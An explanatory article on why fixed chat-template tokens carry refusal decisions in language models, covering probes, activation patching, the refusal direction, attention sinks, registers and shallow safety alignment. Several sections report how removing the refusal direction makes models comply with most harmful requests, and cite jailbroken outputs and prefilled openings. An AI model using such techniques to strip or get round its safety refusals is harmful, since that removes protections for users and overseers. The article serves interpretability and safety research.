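# Why fixed structural tokens carry refusal decisions in language models

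## How a chat prompt reaches a refusal, and which tokens are fixed

A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained to answer requests and to decline some of them. If a user asks how to build a bomb, the model will usually refuse by apologising and saying that it cannot help. It produces a refusal the same way as any other text, by taking in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and computing a probability for every token that could come next. A refusal begins when a token such as "Sorry" gets a higher probability than the tokens that would open an answer.

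Software wraps every request in a chat template before it reaches the model. The template is a fixed format that marks who is speaking and where each turn begins and ends, and its tokens are the same whatever the user asks. Since 2024, researchers who study the internals of chat models have found that they can detect a coming refusal at these tokens and use what they extract there to switch refusal on and off. Following one request through a model is the easiest way to see what information these tokens can carry.

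### The parts of a prompt

Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, makes a convenient example because its weights are public and its template is short. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows a prompt with a single user message, the question "What is France's capital?" The model receives it in this form:

| Part | Tokens, in order | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Start | a start-of-text token | 1 |
| User header | a marker that opens the header, the word "user", a marker that closes it, a double line break | 2 to 5 |
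| Request | the words of the question | 6 onwards |
| End of turn | an end-of-turn token | −5 |
| Assistant header | the opening marker, the word "assistant", the closing marker | −4 to −2 |
| Line break | a double line break, as one token | −1 |

The negative numbers count back from the end of the prompt, as in most papers. The last five tokens form the template region, the fixed tokens between the end of the user's request and the first token of the reply. Many papers call them post-instruction tokens. The model needs the assistant header at the end of the prompt to start a reply, and the line breaks are part of the format, like the markers.

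A prompt can also open with a system message, which holds standing instructions from whoever runs the service. Llama 3.1 kept Llama 3's format for ordinary conversations, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page for Llama 4 lists the same kinds of marker, some with new names. Google's Gemma models and Alibaba's Qwen models use other markers, but their template regions also have five tokens: an end-of-turn token, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, a role word ("model" for Gemma, "assistant" for Qwen) and another line break.

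### How information moves between tokens

At every layer the model holds one vector for each token position. This vector is the hidden state. At the bottom of the network it is the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up from the token's identity alone. Each layer then adds two things to it. Writing $x_i^{(l)}$ for the hidden state at position $i$ and layer $l$,

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = x_i^{(l)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

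where $a$ comes from attention and $m$ from a small feed-forward network. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The feed-forward network works on one position at a time, so attention is the only step that carries information from one token to another.

An attention layer has many heads working in parallel. Each head computes three vectors from every hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ sets a weight $A_{ij}$, and the head's output at position $i$ is the weighted sum of the values:

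$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{n \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_n/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The weights at each position add up to one, so a head has to distribute its full attention even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. Both sums stop at $i$ because of the causal mask, which lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions.

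The causal mask lets template tokens attend to the request only if they come after it. The start token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state at each layer is identical in every prompt. The user header's hidden states are also identical across prompts when no system message precedes it. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, exclude the opening part of the template from their study of refusal because no information about the request can reach it.

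The end-of-turn token also starts from the same embedding in every prompt, but it comes after the whole request, so after a few layers of attention its hidden state can depend on all of it. The token is often called "content-free", which is true only of its embedding. For example, it enters the network with the same vector whether the request is "How to make a bomb" or "How to read a book". If its vectors for the two requests differ at layer 12, attention must have carried the difference over from the request.

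The model chooses the first token of its reply using only the last layer's hidden state at the final line break, the last position in the prompt. If one request leads to "Sorry" and another to "Start", those hidden states must differ, whatever mechanism produced the refusal. A trace of refusal at this position in the last layers is therefore expected. A trace halfway up the network, or four tokens earlier at the end of the user's turn, needs more explanation. Information at that earlier position can influence the first token of the reply only if some later position attends to it.

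### Four kinds of fixed token

A fixed token is one with the same identity and input embedding in every prompt. Research on fixed tokens covers four different cases, and results for one may not apply to the others.

The best-known fixed tokens are leading ones, such as Llama's start token, because they attract so much attention. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that the first token gets the largest weight in 98 percent of attention heads in Llama and other widely used models. A position that receives far more attention than its content explains is called an attention sink. In a model with a causal mask, a sink at the first position cannot hold any information about the request, however much attention it gets.

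Delimiters inside the text, such as full stops, commas and line breaks, also have a constant embedding, but the writer decides where they fall and how many there are. A full stop halfway through a request can carry information only from the text before it. Attention sinks form on these tokens as well. In BERT, an older language model, attention heads in the middle layers concentrate on a marker that separates segments of text, and those in the deep layers concentrate on full stops and commas. BERT has no causal mask, so even its opening marker can gather information from the entire text. Findings about its special tokens are therefore a poor guide to Llama's start token.

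Tokens in the template region have the same embeddings and the same place in every prompt, and they can attend to the whole request. A full stop can have all three properties only if it comes at the end of the request.

Registers are extra tokens with no content of their own that a designer adds to the sequence, or that a model adopts, as working space. Most research on them concerns vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. These models tend to build up unusually large hidden states on patches of empty background. When designers add registers, the large values and the attention that goes with them move onto the added tokens. Su and colleagues note that this relocates the attention sink without removing it. Vision transformers lack a causal mask, so their registers can collect information from the whole image. A chat model has a causal mask, so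 a register could collect information from the whole request only if it came after the request.

### Reading and changing a hidden state

Researchers use three main tools to find out what a hidden state holds and whether it matters. All three require access to the model's internals, so nearly all the published evidence on refusal at template tokens comes from open-weight models, many of them small.

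A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from hidden states. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the hidden state, $W$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples, and $g$ turns the result into the prediction $\hat{y}$. Suppose someone runs a thousand requests through Llama 3, half of them harmful, saves the hidden state of the end-of-turn token at layer 12 each time, and trains a probe on 800 of those states. If the probe labels the remaining 200 correctly, the hidden state at that position contains information about harm. This doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

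Small samples make probes even weaker evidence. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) fitted linear classifiers to ten prompts of each type in Gemma-2-9B, whose hidden states have 3,584 dimensions. They acknowledge that any linear classifier separates so few points perfectly in that many dimensions, and they relied on interventions for their evidence instead.

A difference-in-means direction is simpler. Average the hidden states over harmful requests, average them over harmless ones, and subtract:

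$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

In a toy model with two-number hidden states, if the harmful average is (5, 2) and the harmless average is (1, 2), then $r$ is (4, 0) and the direction runs along the first axis. One intervention adds $r$ to a state, which turns a harmless (1, 2) into the harmful average, (5, 2). Another removes the direction by subtracting the state's component along it, $x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$, where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. This turns (5, 2) into (0, 2). This form of removal overshoots slightly because the first coordinate of the harmless average is 1, not 0, and later methods correct for this.

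Activation patching copies internal values from one run of the model into another. Leong and colleagues explain it with the bomb and the book. The researcher runs the book request and saves the hidden state at some position, then runs the bomb request, overwrites the hidden state at the same position with the saved one, and lets the model carry on. If $m$ is the probability that the model complies, the effect of the patch is

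$$\text{IE} = m(\text{bomb} \mid \text{patched state}) - m(\text{bomb})$$

If compliance rises from 2 percent to 60 percent, the effect is 0.58, and the overwritten state evidently helped maintain the refusal. Leong and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same token length to keep positions aligned.

The patch can also go the other way, from the bomb run into the book run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes the two experiments as tests of necessity and of sufficiency. If the book state breaks the refusal, the original state was necessary for it. If the bomb state makes the model refuse to discuss reading, that state is sufficient. Sufficiency doesn't show that the model recognises harm at the patched token. If the model recognised harm entirely at the request's own tokens and the end-of-turn token only relayed the result, patching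 the end-of-turn token alone would still produce a refusal, and the test would not reveal the role of the request's tokens.

### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to the template region, although its question was how simple the internal mechanism for refusal is. The team studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, they computed a difference-in-means direction between harmful and harmless instructions at every layer and every post-instruction token, then tested these candidate directions to pick one.

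A good candidate direction had to make the model refuse harmless requests when added. Removing it had to stop refusals of harmful requests while leaving the output on harmless requests nearly unchanged. They scored refusal by the probability of typical opening words such as "I", a shortcut that can mistake compliance for refusal, because "I can do that!" starts with the same word. They discarded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction can simply push the output towards certain words.

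Arditi and colleagues found that changing one direction per model was enough to suppress or induce refusal. Removing it from the residual stream at all layers and positions largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones. This refusal direction has since become a standard tool, and others have reproduced the effect, though its strength varies. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested removal on 512 harmful prompts. Qwen2.5-7B then complied with about nine in ten, and Gemma-2-9B with a little under half. For Gemma-2-27B, the selection procedure of Arditi and colleagues found no usable direction.

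Two papers cast doubt on the idea that models represent refusal as a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, unanswerable requests and requests the model lacks the ability to fulfil. These directions were clearly distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them raised the refusal rate in much the same way, but the style of the refusal depended on which one was added.

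Khindkar and Povarova got a similar result when they added the harm direction to questions about Gemma's system prompt, which the model already declined to answer. Gemma still declined, but it used words like "harmful" and "illegal" about four times as often. The refusal direction is therefore best thought of as an effective way to control refusal, though the structure behind it is more complex.

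In nine of the 13 models, the chosen direction came from the last token of the prompt. In both Llama 3 models, it came from the end-of-turn token, fifth from last, at layer 12 of 32 in the smaller model and layer 25 of 80 in the larger.

In COSMIC, Siu and colleagues also take their candidates from the last five post-instruction tokens, and they give two reasons. First, each of these positions holds the same token in every prompt, so the averages pick up less of the requests' subject matter. Comparing the last words of the requests, such as "bomb" and "book", would have mixed the meanings of those words with whatever marks a refusal. Second, these positions come just as the model prepares its first output token, when a decision about the reply should be available.

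COSMIC scores its candidates differently, ignoring the output words. It looks for the direction that, when added, makes the hidden states of harmless prompts most similar to those of harmful ones, and when removed does the reverse. Siu and colleagues ran both scoring methods on the same models, which allows a comparison:

| Model | Chosen by output words | Chosen by COSMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | end-of-turn token, layer 12 | line break (−1), layer 11 |
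| Llama-3.1-70B | end-of-turn token, layer 25 | end-of-turn token, layer 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | line break (−1), layer 15 | line break (−1), layer 15 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | turn-opening marker (−3), layer 50 | turn-opening marker (−3), layer 49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | line break (−1), layer 23 | role word (−2), layer 23 |

The layer barely changes between the two methods, but the token sometimes does. In Llama-3-8B it moves from one end of the template region to the other, which suggests that usable versions of the direction exist at several of these positions at once. Siu and colleagues are also wary of the last token. In Llama-3.1-70B, the scores for the four other positions peaked between layers 25 and 35, while the last token's score kept rising in later layers. They attribute this to its closeness to the reply, because a change there has a strong immediate effect on the first output token even if it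 has little to do with how the model represents refusal. They filter out such late candidates.

Later papers have continued to read refusal at template tokens. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) takes the refusal direction from last-token states over 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reads refusal at the fifth-to-last token in Llama-3.1-8B and at the last token in Qwen3-8B. Joad and colleagues go further and treat the token just before the reply as the model's "decision state" for part of their analysis.

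This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The five papers share a method that takes candidates only from the template region, so it always finds its best candidate there, and their findings are not independent. The interventions don't settle the location either. Arditi and colleagues extracted the direction at one template token but removed it at every position, including the words of the request. Their result shows that the models need the direction somewhere to refuse, but not whether they need it at the template.

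In Llama 3, a refusal is readable in a simple form at the end-of-turn token less than halfway through the network, but nothing in the architecture requires this. The model could have kept that information on the words of the request until the last layers. Perhaps it uses the fixed tokens as a workspace because they have little content of their own to preserve. Or safety training may have tied refusal to them, since the same few tokens preceded every refusal in training. Or they may just lie on the route from the request to the reply, and pass on a decision that the model has already made.

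## The view that fixed tokens are the model's workspace

A transformer has no separate memory, so anything it works out about a whole request, such as its language, its topic or the danger of answering it, has to be stored in the hidden state of some token. The request's own words are poorly suited to this, because the hidden state at "bomb", for example, already represents what the word means in its sentence. A fixed token has no such meaning to preserve, so the model loses little by overwriting its hidden state. On the workspace view, refusal is readable at these tokens because the model uses them to collect information about the whole request, which a refusal depends on.

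With a shared collecting point, the model also has to summarize the request only once. If every token of a reply depends on whether a 200-word request is dangerous, one position can attend to all 200 words and the others can attend to that position.

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) gives a small example of a neutral token making a computation easier. One of its programs, written in a language whose operations match a transformer's, counts how often each letter occurs in a string. Attention computes averages, so a head that attends equally to every "a" gets the same result from two as from four. A start token solves this if it has the value 1, every letter has the value 0, and the head attends equally to the start token and the a's. The output is then 1/3 for two a's and 1/5 for four, which a feed-forward network can turn into a count.

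Without the start token, the program needs a second head. Trained models showed the same difference. With a start token, the best one-head model reached 100 percent accuracy. Without one, one-head models averaged 91.9 percent and two-head models averaged 99.9 percent. In this example, the start token helps because its value never changes, and it stores nothing about the string.

### From separators to registers

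Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) considered the workspace idea for BERT in *What Does BERT Look At?* and came to doubt it. They measured attention over 1,000 Wikipedia passages, most of them 128 tokens long and each containing two separator tokens. In layers 6 to 10, the separators got more than half of BERT's attention, compared with the roughly 1/64 they would get if it were spread evenly. But more than 90 percent of the attention from separators went to the separators themselves. To collect information about their segment for other heads to use, they would have to attend broadly over the text.

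Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to a separator when its usual function doesn't apply. For example, one head links direct objects to their verbs, and for words that aren't nouns it attends mostly to a separator. They also estimated that, from layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to separators would change BERT's output very little. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) showed how a token can get so much attention and have so little effect. When they counted the size of the value vectors as well as the attention weights, they found that BERT draws little from its special tokens.

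BERT's opening marker behaved differently: in the last layer, its attention was about as broad as if it were spread evenly over 49 tokens. BERT's training used this token's final hidden state to judge whether one passage followed another, so collecting information there would help with that task. A fixed token can evidently collect information from other tokens when the output depends on it.

In language models that generate text, the excess attention falls mainly on the first few tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, discovered how much models rely on these tokens while trying to process very long texts. To save memory, they kept only the latest 1,024 tokens. Llama-2-13B broke down once the first tokens had dropped out. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, was 5,158. When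 they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the original four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the meaning of those tokens hardly mattered.

Xiao and colleagues also pretrained small models with a dedicated extra token at the start of every text. These models needed only that token to stay stable, whereas ordinary ones needed several. Language models therefore learn to depend on a contentless token if they are trained with one. But a token at the start of a text can't serve as a workspace, because the causal mask prevents it from receiving information from later tokens. Xiao and colleagues explain its role as absorbing surplus attention.

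The strongest evidence for a workspace comes from vision transformers. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied image patches with unusually large hidden states in DINOv2, an image model from Meta. In the largest version of the model, about 2 percent of patches had such states, which emerged around layer 15 of 40 in patches that closely resembled their neighbours. Only the three largest versions had them.

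Probes showed that these high-norm patches held less local information and more global information than ordinary patches. A linear probe identified a patch's position in the image 41.7 percent of the time for ordinary patches and 22.8 percent for high-norm ones. When the task was to classify the whole image from a single patch, high-norm patches gave higher accuracy than ordinary ones, at 79.1 against 17.1 percent on a dataset of aircraft and 69.0 against 65.8 percent on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and use them to "store, process and retrieve" global information. They proposed registers to serve this purpose instead.

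*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) then traced the outliers to a few neurons. In OpenCLIP, another image model, fewer than ten neurons consistently fired strongly on the patches that were about to become outliers. Jiang and colleagues added a blank token, all zeros, that the model had never seen in training. They copied each neuron's highest activation onto it and set that neuron to zero everywhere else. The large norms and the attention moved to the blank token.

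The same method worked in DINOv2, where a probe on the blank token classified ImageNet pictures with 84.5 percent accuracy. This matched the accuracy from the original outlier patches and exceeded the 73.3 percent from a patch at the centre of the image. Switching the neurons off instead cut OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20 percent. These models evidently need the computation, but it can take place at almost any token.

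Researchers have since used registers to carry information. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) takes several images as input, gives each image its own registers, and uses them to pass global information between images. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*, took register features from a frozen model and fed them to an image generator. This slightly improved the FID score, which falls as generated images look more like real ones, from 20.5 to 20.1. However, added registers may not hold exactly the same information as the outlier patches did. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) associates registers with high-level visual concepts, and outlier patches more with structure and texture.

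### Two computations behind one attention pattern

BERT's separators and DINOv2's background patches both attract far more attention than their content explains, apparently for opposite reasons. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two cases by the size of the sink's value vector. A no-op sink has a value vector close to zero, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary size, which the head adds to every position that attends to the sink.

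They first produced each kind of sink in a toy model. In the no-op task, a single head receives 32 random vectors. It has to add nothing to those marked by a fixed direction and make a real update to the rest. The trained head did this with a sink. In the version used for interventions, vectors that needed no update put 99.3 percent of their attention on a dedicated start token, compared with 1.2 percent for the others. The start token's value vector had a norm (length) of 0.063, about 125 times smaller than that of an ordinary value vector.

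A short proof shows why a strong sink in this task must have a small value vector. Suppose a head gives the sink all its attention except a fraction $\epsilon$. Its output is at least $(1-\epsilon)$ times the sink's value vector $v_s$, plus a mixture of other value vectors. If $V_{\max}$ is the largest value norm, that mixture has a norm of at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$. It can cancel only that much of the sink's contribution, so if the output norm is to stay below $\delta$,

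$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

If the leftover fraction is 0.05, the largest value norm is 5.5 and the output norm is 0.1, then the sink's value norm can be at most (0.1 + 0.275)/0.95, or about 0.39, which is 7 percent of the largest. The bound is useful only for strong sinks. With a leftover fraction of 0.5, it rises to 5.7, which is already above the largest value norm, so it doesn't constrain the sink.

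In the broadcast task, a two-layer model has to find one vector in the sequence, rotate it and add the result to every position. The vector to be copied is the one that points furthest along a fixed direction, so its place varies from one sequence to the next. Here the sink's value vector was as long as any other, with a norm of about 5.5. The updates also had a recognisable shape. When nearly all attention goes to one token, each position receives that token's value vector multiplied by its own attention weight:

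$$O \approx A_s v_s^\top$$

where $O$ holds the updates for all positions and $A_s$ their attention weights on the sink. If $v_s$ is (2, 4), for example, a position with weight 0.9 receives (1.8, 3.6) and one with weight 0.95 receives (1.9, 3.8). All the updates lie along one line, which makes $O$ a matrix of rank one. A broadcast sink therefore combines an ordinary value norm with nearly rank-one updates.

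Fesser and colleagues checked these signatures by intervening on the sinks. The table shows the model's error on each task after each intervention. The broadcast results come from the second layer.

| Change to the sink | Error, no-op task | Error, broadcast task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| Set its value to zero | 0.019 | 3.073 |
| Insert the sink's value from another sequence | 0.019 | 1.949 |
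| Insert an ordinary token's value from another sequence | 0.500 | 2.013 |
| Remove attention to it | 0.144 | 2.269 |

The third change is the most informative for the broadcast task. It raised the error because the model was now broadcasting the other sequence's vector. The error relative to the correct answer for that vector fell from 1.914 to 0.230. Inserting an ordinary token's value disturbed the output just as much but brought it no closer to that answer.

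The first layer of the same model also had a strong sink, and zeroing its value raised the error to 4.365. But inserting the sink value from another sequence transferred almost none of that sequence's content. A sink can be necessary for the model to work without containing the content, so deleting it is a poor test of what information it holds.

Both kinds of sink appeared in large image models. In DINOv2's largest version, the sinks formed two clusters. Sinks in the early and middle layers had value norms below a fifth of the ordinary level, as expected of no-op sinks. Sinks in deeper layers had ordinary value norms and nearly rank-one updates, which matches broadcasting. Zeroing the value of a no-op-like sink barely changed the model's final output, but giving the sink an ordinary value changed the output considerably. Zeroing the value of a broadcast-like sink also had a large effect.

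One result in this last group counts against the workspace view. When Fesser and colleagues replaced a broadcast-like sink's value with the value from a different image, the output changed much less than when they inserted an ordinary value. In the heads they tested, the sink added much the same vector whatever the image showed. This makes the sink more like the constant start token in the letter-counting program than a shared memory. The result is compatible with the probes of Darcet and colleagues, because a hidden state can hold information about an image that these heads don't pass on. But it weakens the inference that if a token holds information about the image, the model uses that token to share it.

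Registers take over both computations. In a DINOv2 model with four registers, the sinks on the registers formed the same two clusters, and most of these sinks were no-op-like.

A gate multiplies a head's output by learned factors between 0 and 1, so the head can suppress its output without a sink. Fesser and colleagues trained one image model with gates and one without. Gating reduced no-op-like sinks from 0.25 per image to none and, less expectedly, increased broadcast-like sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. The decrease depends on a loose definition of a sink, but the increase also appears under stricter ones.

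They then gave the gated model another route for shared information, a pooled vector that belongs to no token, and penalised attention for carrying shared updates. Broadcast-like sinks dropped to 0.53 per image, and accuracy stayed close to the original model's. In the toy model, adding the route without the penalty changed little, and attention still carried the broadcast. These experiments suggest that transformers have a use for a signal shared across positions and tend to send it through a token even when they have another route.

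### Chat-template tokens in image generators

The closest parallel to refusal comes from text-to-image models. A diffusion transformer generates an image by removing noise step by step, with text and image tokens attending to each other in one sequence. Qwen-Image encodes its prompts with a chat model, so its text input ends with the same five template tokens that end a Qwen chat prompt. In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined what those tokens do.

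On 553 short prompts, averaging eight content tokens, the five fixed template tokens received 76 percent of the attention that image tokens gave to text. The end-of-turn token was the most-attended text token in 54 percent of all combinations of head, layer and denoising step. On prompts ten times as long, the template's share fell to 29 percent, but each template token still got about seven times as much attention as a content token.

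In FLUX.2, an image generator with a different template, 92 percent of this attention went to fixed tokens. The word "that" in the system message often received the most, so a fixed token doesn't have to be a special marker to become a sink.

When the template tokens enter the image model, their vectors contain little information about the prompt. Li and colleagues averaged these vectors over 100 prompts, then substituted the average for the original vectors in 40 other prompts. Most pictures barely changed, with a median similarity of 0.99 to the originals, although a few showed a different object.

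Inside the image model, the same tokens matter much more. Li and colleagues ran the prompts "An apple" and "A banana" and copied the template tokens' queries, keys and values from the banana run into the apple run, one block of layers after another. The picture changed drastically once they had replaced a fraction of the blocks. When they did the same with the prompt's own words, the picture still showed an apple until they had replaced nearly all the blocks.

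To find out how the template tokens get their information, Li and colleagues blocked parts of the attention. The apple stayed largely intact when the template tokens couldn't attend to the prompt's words, but it was destroyed within two blocks when they couldn't attend to the image tokens. They conclude that the prompt's meaning enters the image tokens in the first block and passes from there to the template tokens in the second. Later layers can then retrieve it by attending to the template.

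This supports the workspace view more directly than the work on registers, since nobody designed the template tokens to serve as a workspace. It is less certain whether they carry the object's identity. Copying in the template tokens from the banana run pushed the picture towards what the model draws without a prompt, a portrait of a person, and never produced a banana.

Another experiment did turn the apple into a banana, by transplanting about 18 percent of the model's 1,440 attention heads, starting with those that attended least to the prompt's words. But it also copied the image tokens' queries, keys and values, so it doesn't isolate the template's effect. Li and colleagues accept that the prompt's words and especially the image tokens carry part of the object's identity. The template tokens are clearly needed, but swapping them alone has not transferred content the way it did in the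 toy broadcast model.

Pruning gives a similarly mixed result, in which heads that attend to the template matter more than heads that attend to the prompt, but less than a random selection. Li and colleagues silenced 288 heads during the last 80 percent of the denoising steps and measured how often the picture matched the prompt. The score was 76.1 percent without pruning, 75.5 percent after removing the heads that attended most to the prompt's words, and 69.6 percent after removing those that attended most to the template. Removing heads at random lowered it to 51.3 percent.

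### What the view predicts for refusal

If template tokens are a chat model's workspace, their role should not be specific to refusal. Probes on the end-of-turn token should detect other properties of the whole request, such as its language or topic, about as well as they detect harmfulness. Another neutral token in the same position should also serve the same purpose, as the blank token did in the vision models.

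The view also predicts that, inside the attention heads, later positions attend to the template tokens, and that the value vectors there are of ordinary size and differ between harmful and harmless requests. Copying those vectors from a bomb request into a book request should make the model refuse, and copying them the other way should make it comply. Heavy attention to the template would not be enough to support the view, because a no-op sink produces the same pattern.

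The term "attention sink" can hide this distinction. Su and colleagues define attention sinks as tokens that receive disproportionate attention while contributing little information. A token that served as working memory would not fit that definition, however much attention it received, because it would contribute information. Whether sinks in language models hold content has to be measured.

Most of the evidence for the view comes from image models, and the causal mask makes it hard to apply to chat models. In DINOv2 and Qwen-Image, every other token can use what a shared token holds, whereas in a chat model only the remaining template tokens and the reply can use what a template token holds. Template tokens could still serve as a workspace, since a reply may run to hundreds of tokens, but their role would be narrower than that of registers in vision models.

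Li and colleagues leave open why contentless template tokens take on this role. If this happens in transformers generally, a chat model should already gather information at the boundaries between turns before it learns to refuse anything. Safety training would then only have to teach the model how to act on that information.

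## The view that safety training tied refusal to the template

A second explanation gives safety training the main role, whereas the workspace view treats it as a late and minor addition. A base model has only learned to continue text, and nothing in particular makes it rely on the word "assistant". Developers then train it on examples in which the same few tokens always stand between the request and the reply. On this view, refusal depends on those tokens because training made them the easiest ones to use, and a different training format would have made refusal depend on something else.

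Leong and colleagues call the result template-anchored safety alignment. They describe it as a shortcut in which the model bases its safety decisions on information gathered in the template region and relies too little on the request itself.

### Why training might favour the template

In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form of safety training, the developer shows the model a harmful request, the template region and a written refusal, then adjusts the weights to make that refusal more probable. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$, the quantity to reduce is

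$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The first term in the loss is for the word that opens the refusal, such as "Sorry". The model predicts this word from the hidden state at the last template token, so the loss can fall only if that state differs between harmful and harmless requests.

The model could get the difference between harmful and harmless requests from the words of the request, but their identity, number and position change from one example to the next. The template tokens stay the same, so the key at "assistant" always starts from the same embedding, and an attention head can learn to attend to it the same way for every request. The head can then use whatever earlier layers have stored there, whether the request was about bombs or bank fraud.

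The template tokens also come before every helpful reply, so their presence alone can't determine whether the model refuses. Training can only tie refusal to the hidden states at these tokens, which depend on the request. The training view therefore requires the model to gather information at the template, as the workspace view does. The two views differ over whether the model would have relied on the template without safety training.

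*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) shows that safety training has to make only a small change. It compared the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained versions on 330 harmful requests. The trained Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time, and the trained Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7 percent of the time.

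They then prefilled openings like these for the base models. With "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent for Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for Gemma. "I cannot" alone reduced it to 16.4 percent for Llama and 8.7 percent for Gemma. The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text that someone who starts by declining doesn't usually go on to help.

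Training can therefore achieve most of its effect by changing the opening alone, and Qi and colleagues found that it does little more. They took harmful answers to the same requests, written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5, and compared the predictions of the trained and base models at each token. Their measure was the KL divergence,

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token $w$. It is zero if the models agree exactly. If one model gives "Sorry" 90 percent and "Sure" 10 percent while the other gives each 50 percent, it is about 0.37. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens of the answer than later on, a pattern that Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment.

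They trace it to the training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates replies written by people, who have no reason to write half a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model gets a reward or a penalty for replies it generates itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never begins a harmful answer, so it gets no penalty for failing to recover from one.

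The model predicts the first reply token at the last template token, so shallow alignment implies that training changed what the model computes there. But it doesn't obviously explain the earlier trace of refusal at Llama 3's end-of-turn token.

### Attention and influence at the template

Leong and colleagues looked for the shortcut in six safety-trained models with 2 to 9 billion parameters: two from the Gemma 2 family, two from the Llama 3 family, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They took their harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Matching the lengths of harmful and harmless requests matters because longer requests give a model more positions to attend to.

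Their first measure tracks where the last token of the prompt looks. For each head, they added up the attention weights from the last position $T$ to all positions in a region $R$, averaged the total over the requests, and compared the two kinds of request:

$$\alpha_R = \text{mean}\Big(\sum_{i \in R} A_{T,i}\Big), \qquad \delta_R = \alpha_R^{\text{harmful}} - \alpha_R^{\text{harmless}}$$

Suppose a head gives 50 percent of its attention to the words of harmless requests, 30 percent to the template region, and the rest to the opening tokens. On harmful requests, it gives 25 percent to the words and 55 percent to the template region. Its shift is −0.25 for the request and +0.25 for the template.

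Across the six models, shifts in attention to the template region had a longer tail on the positive side, and shifts in attention to the request had a longer tail on the negative side. When the request was harmful, some heads shifted their attention strongly towards the template, and fewer shifted as far the other way. The two findings are not independent, because attention that leaves the request must go to other tokens.

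In one attention head in layer 17 of Llama-3-8B, the final line break attends mainly to the word "tea" when given a harmless request about tea, but shifts to "assistant" when the request is harmful.

This pattern fits the shortcut, but it could also be a result of refusing. A model needs the word "tea" from the request to start explaining how to brew tea, whereas "I cannot help with that" needs no noun from the request. When the model refuses, the head may therefore attend to "assistant" by default, without affecting the output, and attention weights alone can't rule that out.

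The second experiment tests what the template tokens contribute. Leong and colleagues first gave each request a compliance score, $m(x) = x_T \cdot d$, where $x_T$ is the last layer's hidden state at the final token and $d$ is the difference-in-means direction from harmful to harmless requests in those hidden states. A higher score means the model looks more likely to comply.

In cross-validation, this probe classified requests with 98.7 percent accuracy. Because its labels were "harmful" and "harmless" rather than "refused" and "answered", it measures compliance only to the extent that the models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

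They then patched value vectors from the harmless request into the run on the harmful request, at either the request's words or the template tokens. They left the last token unpatched because the score comes directly from its hidden state. To compare models, they divided the change in the score by the distance between the two requests' scores.

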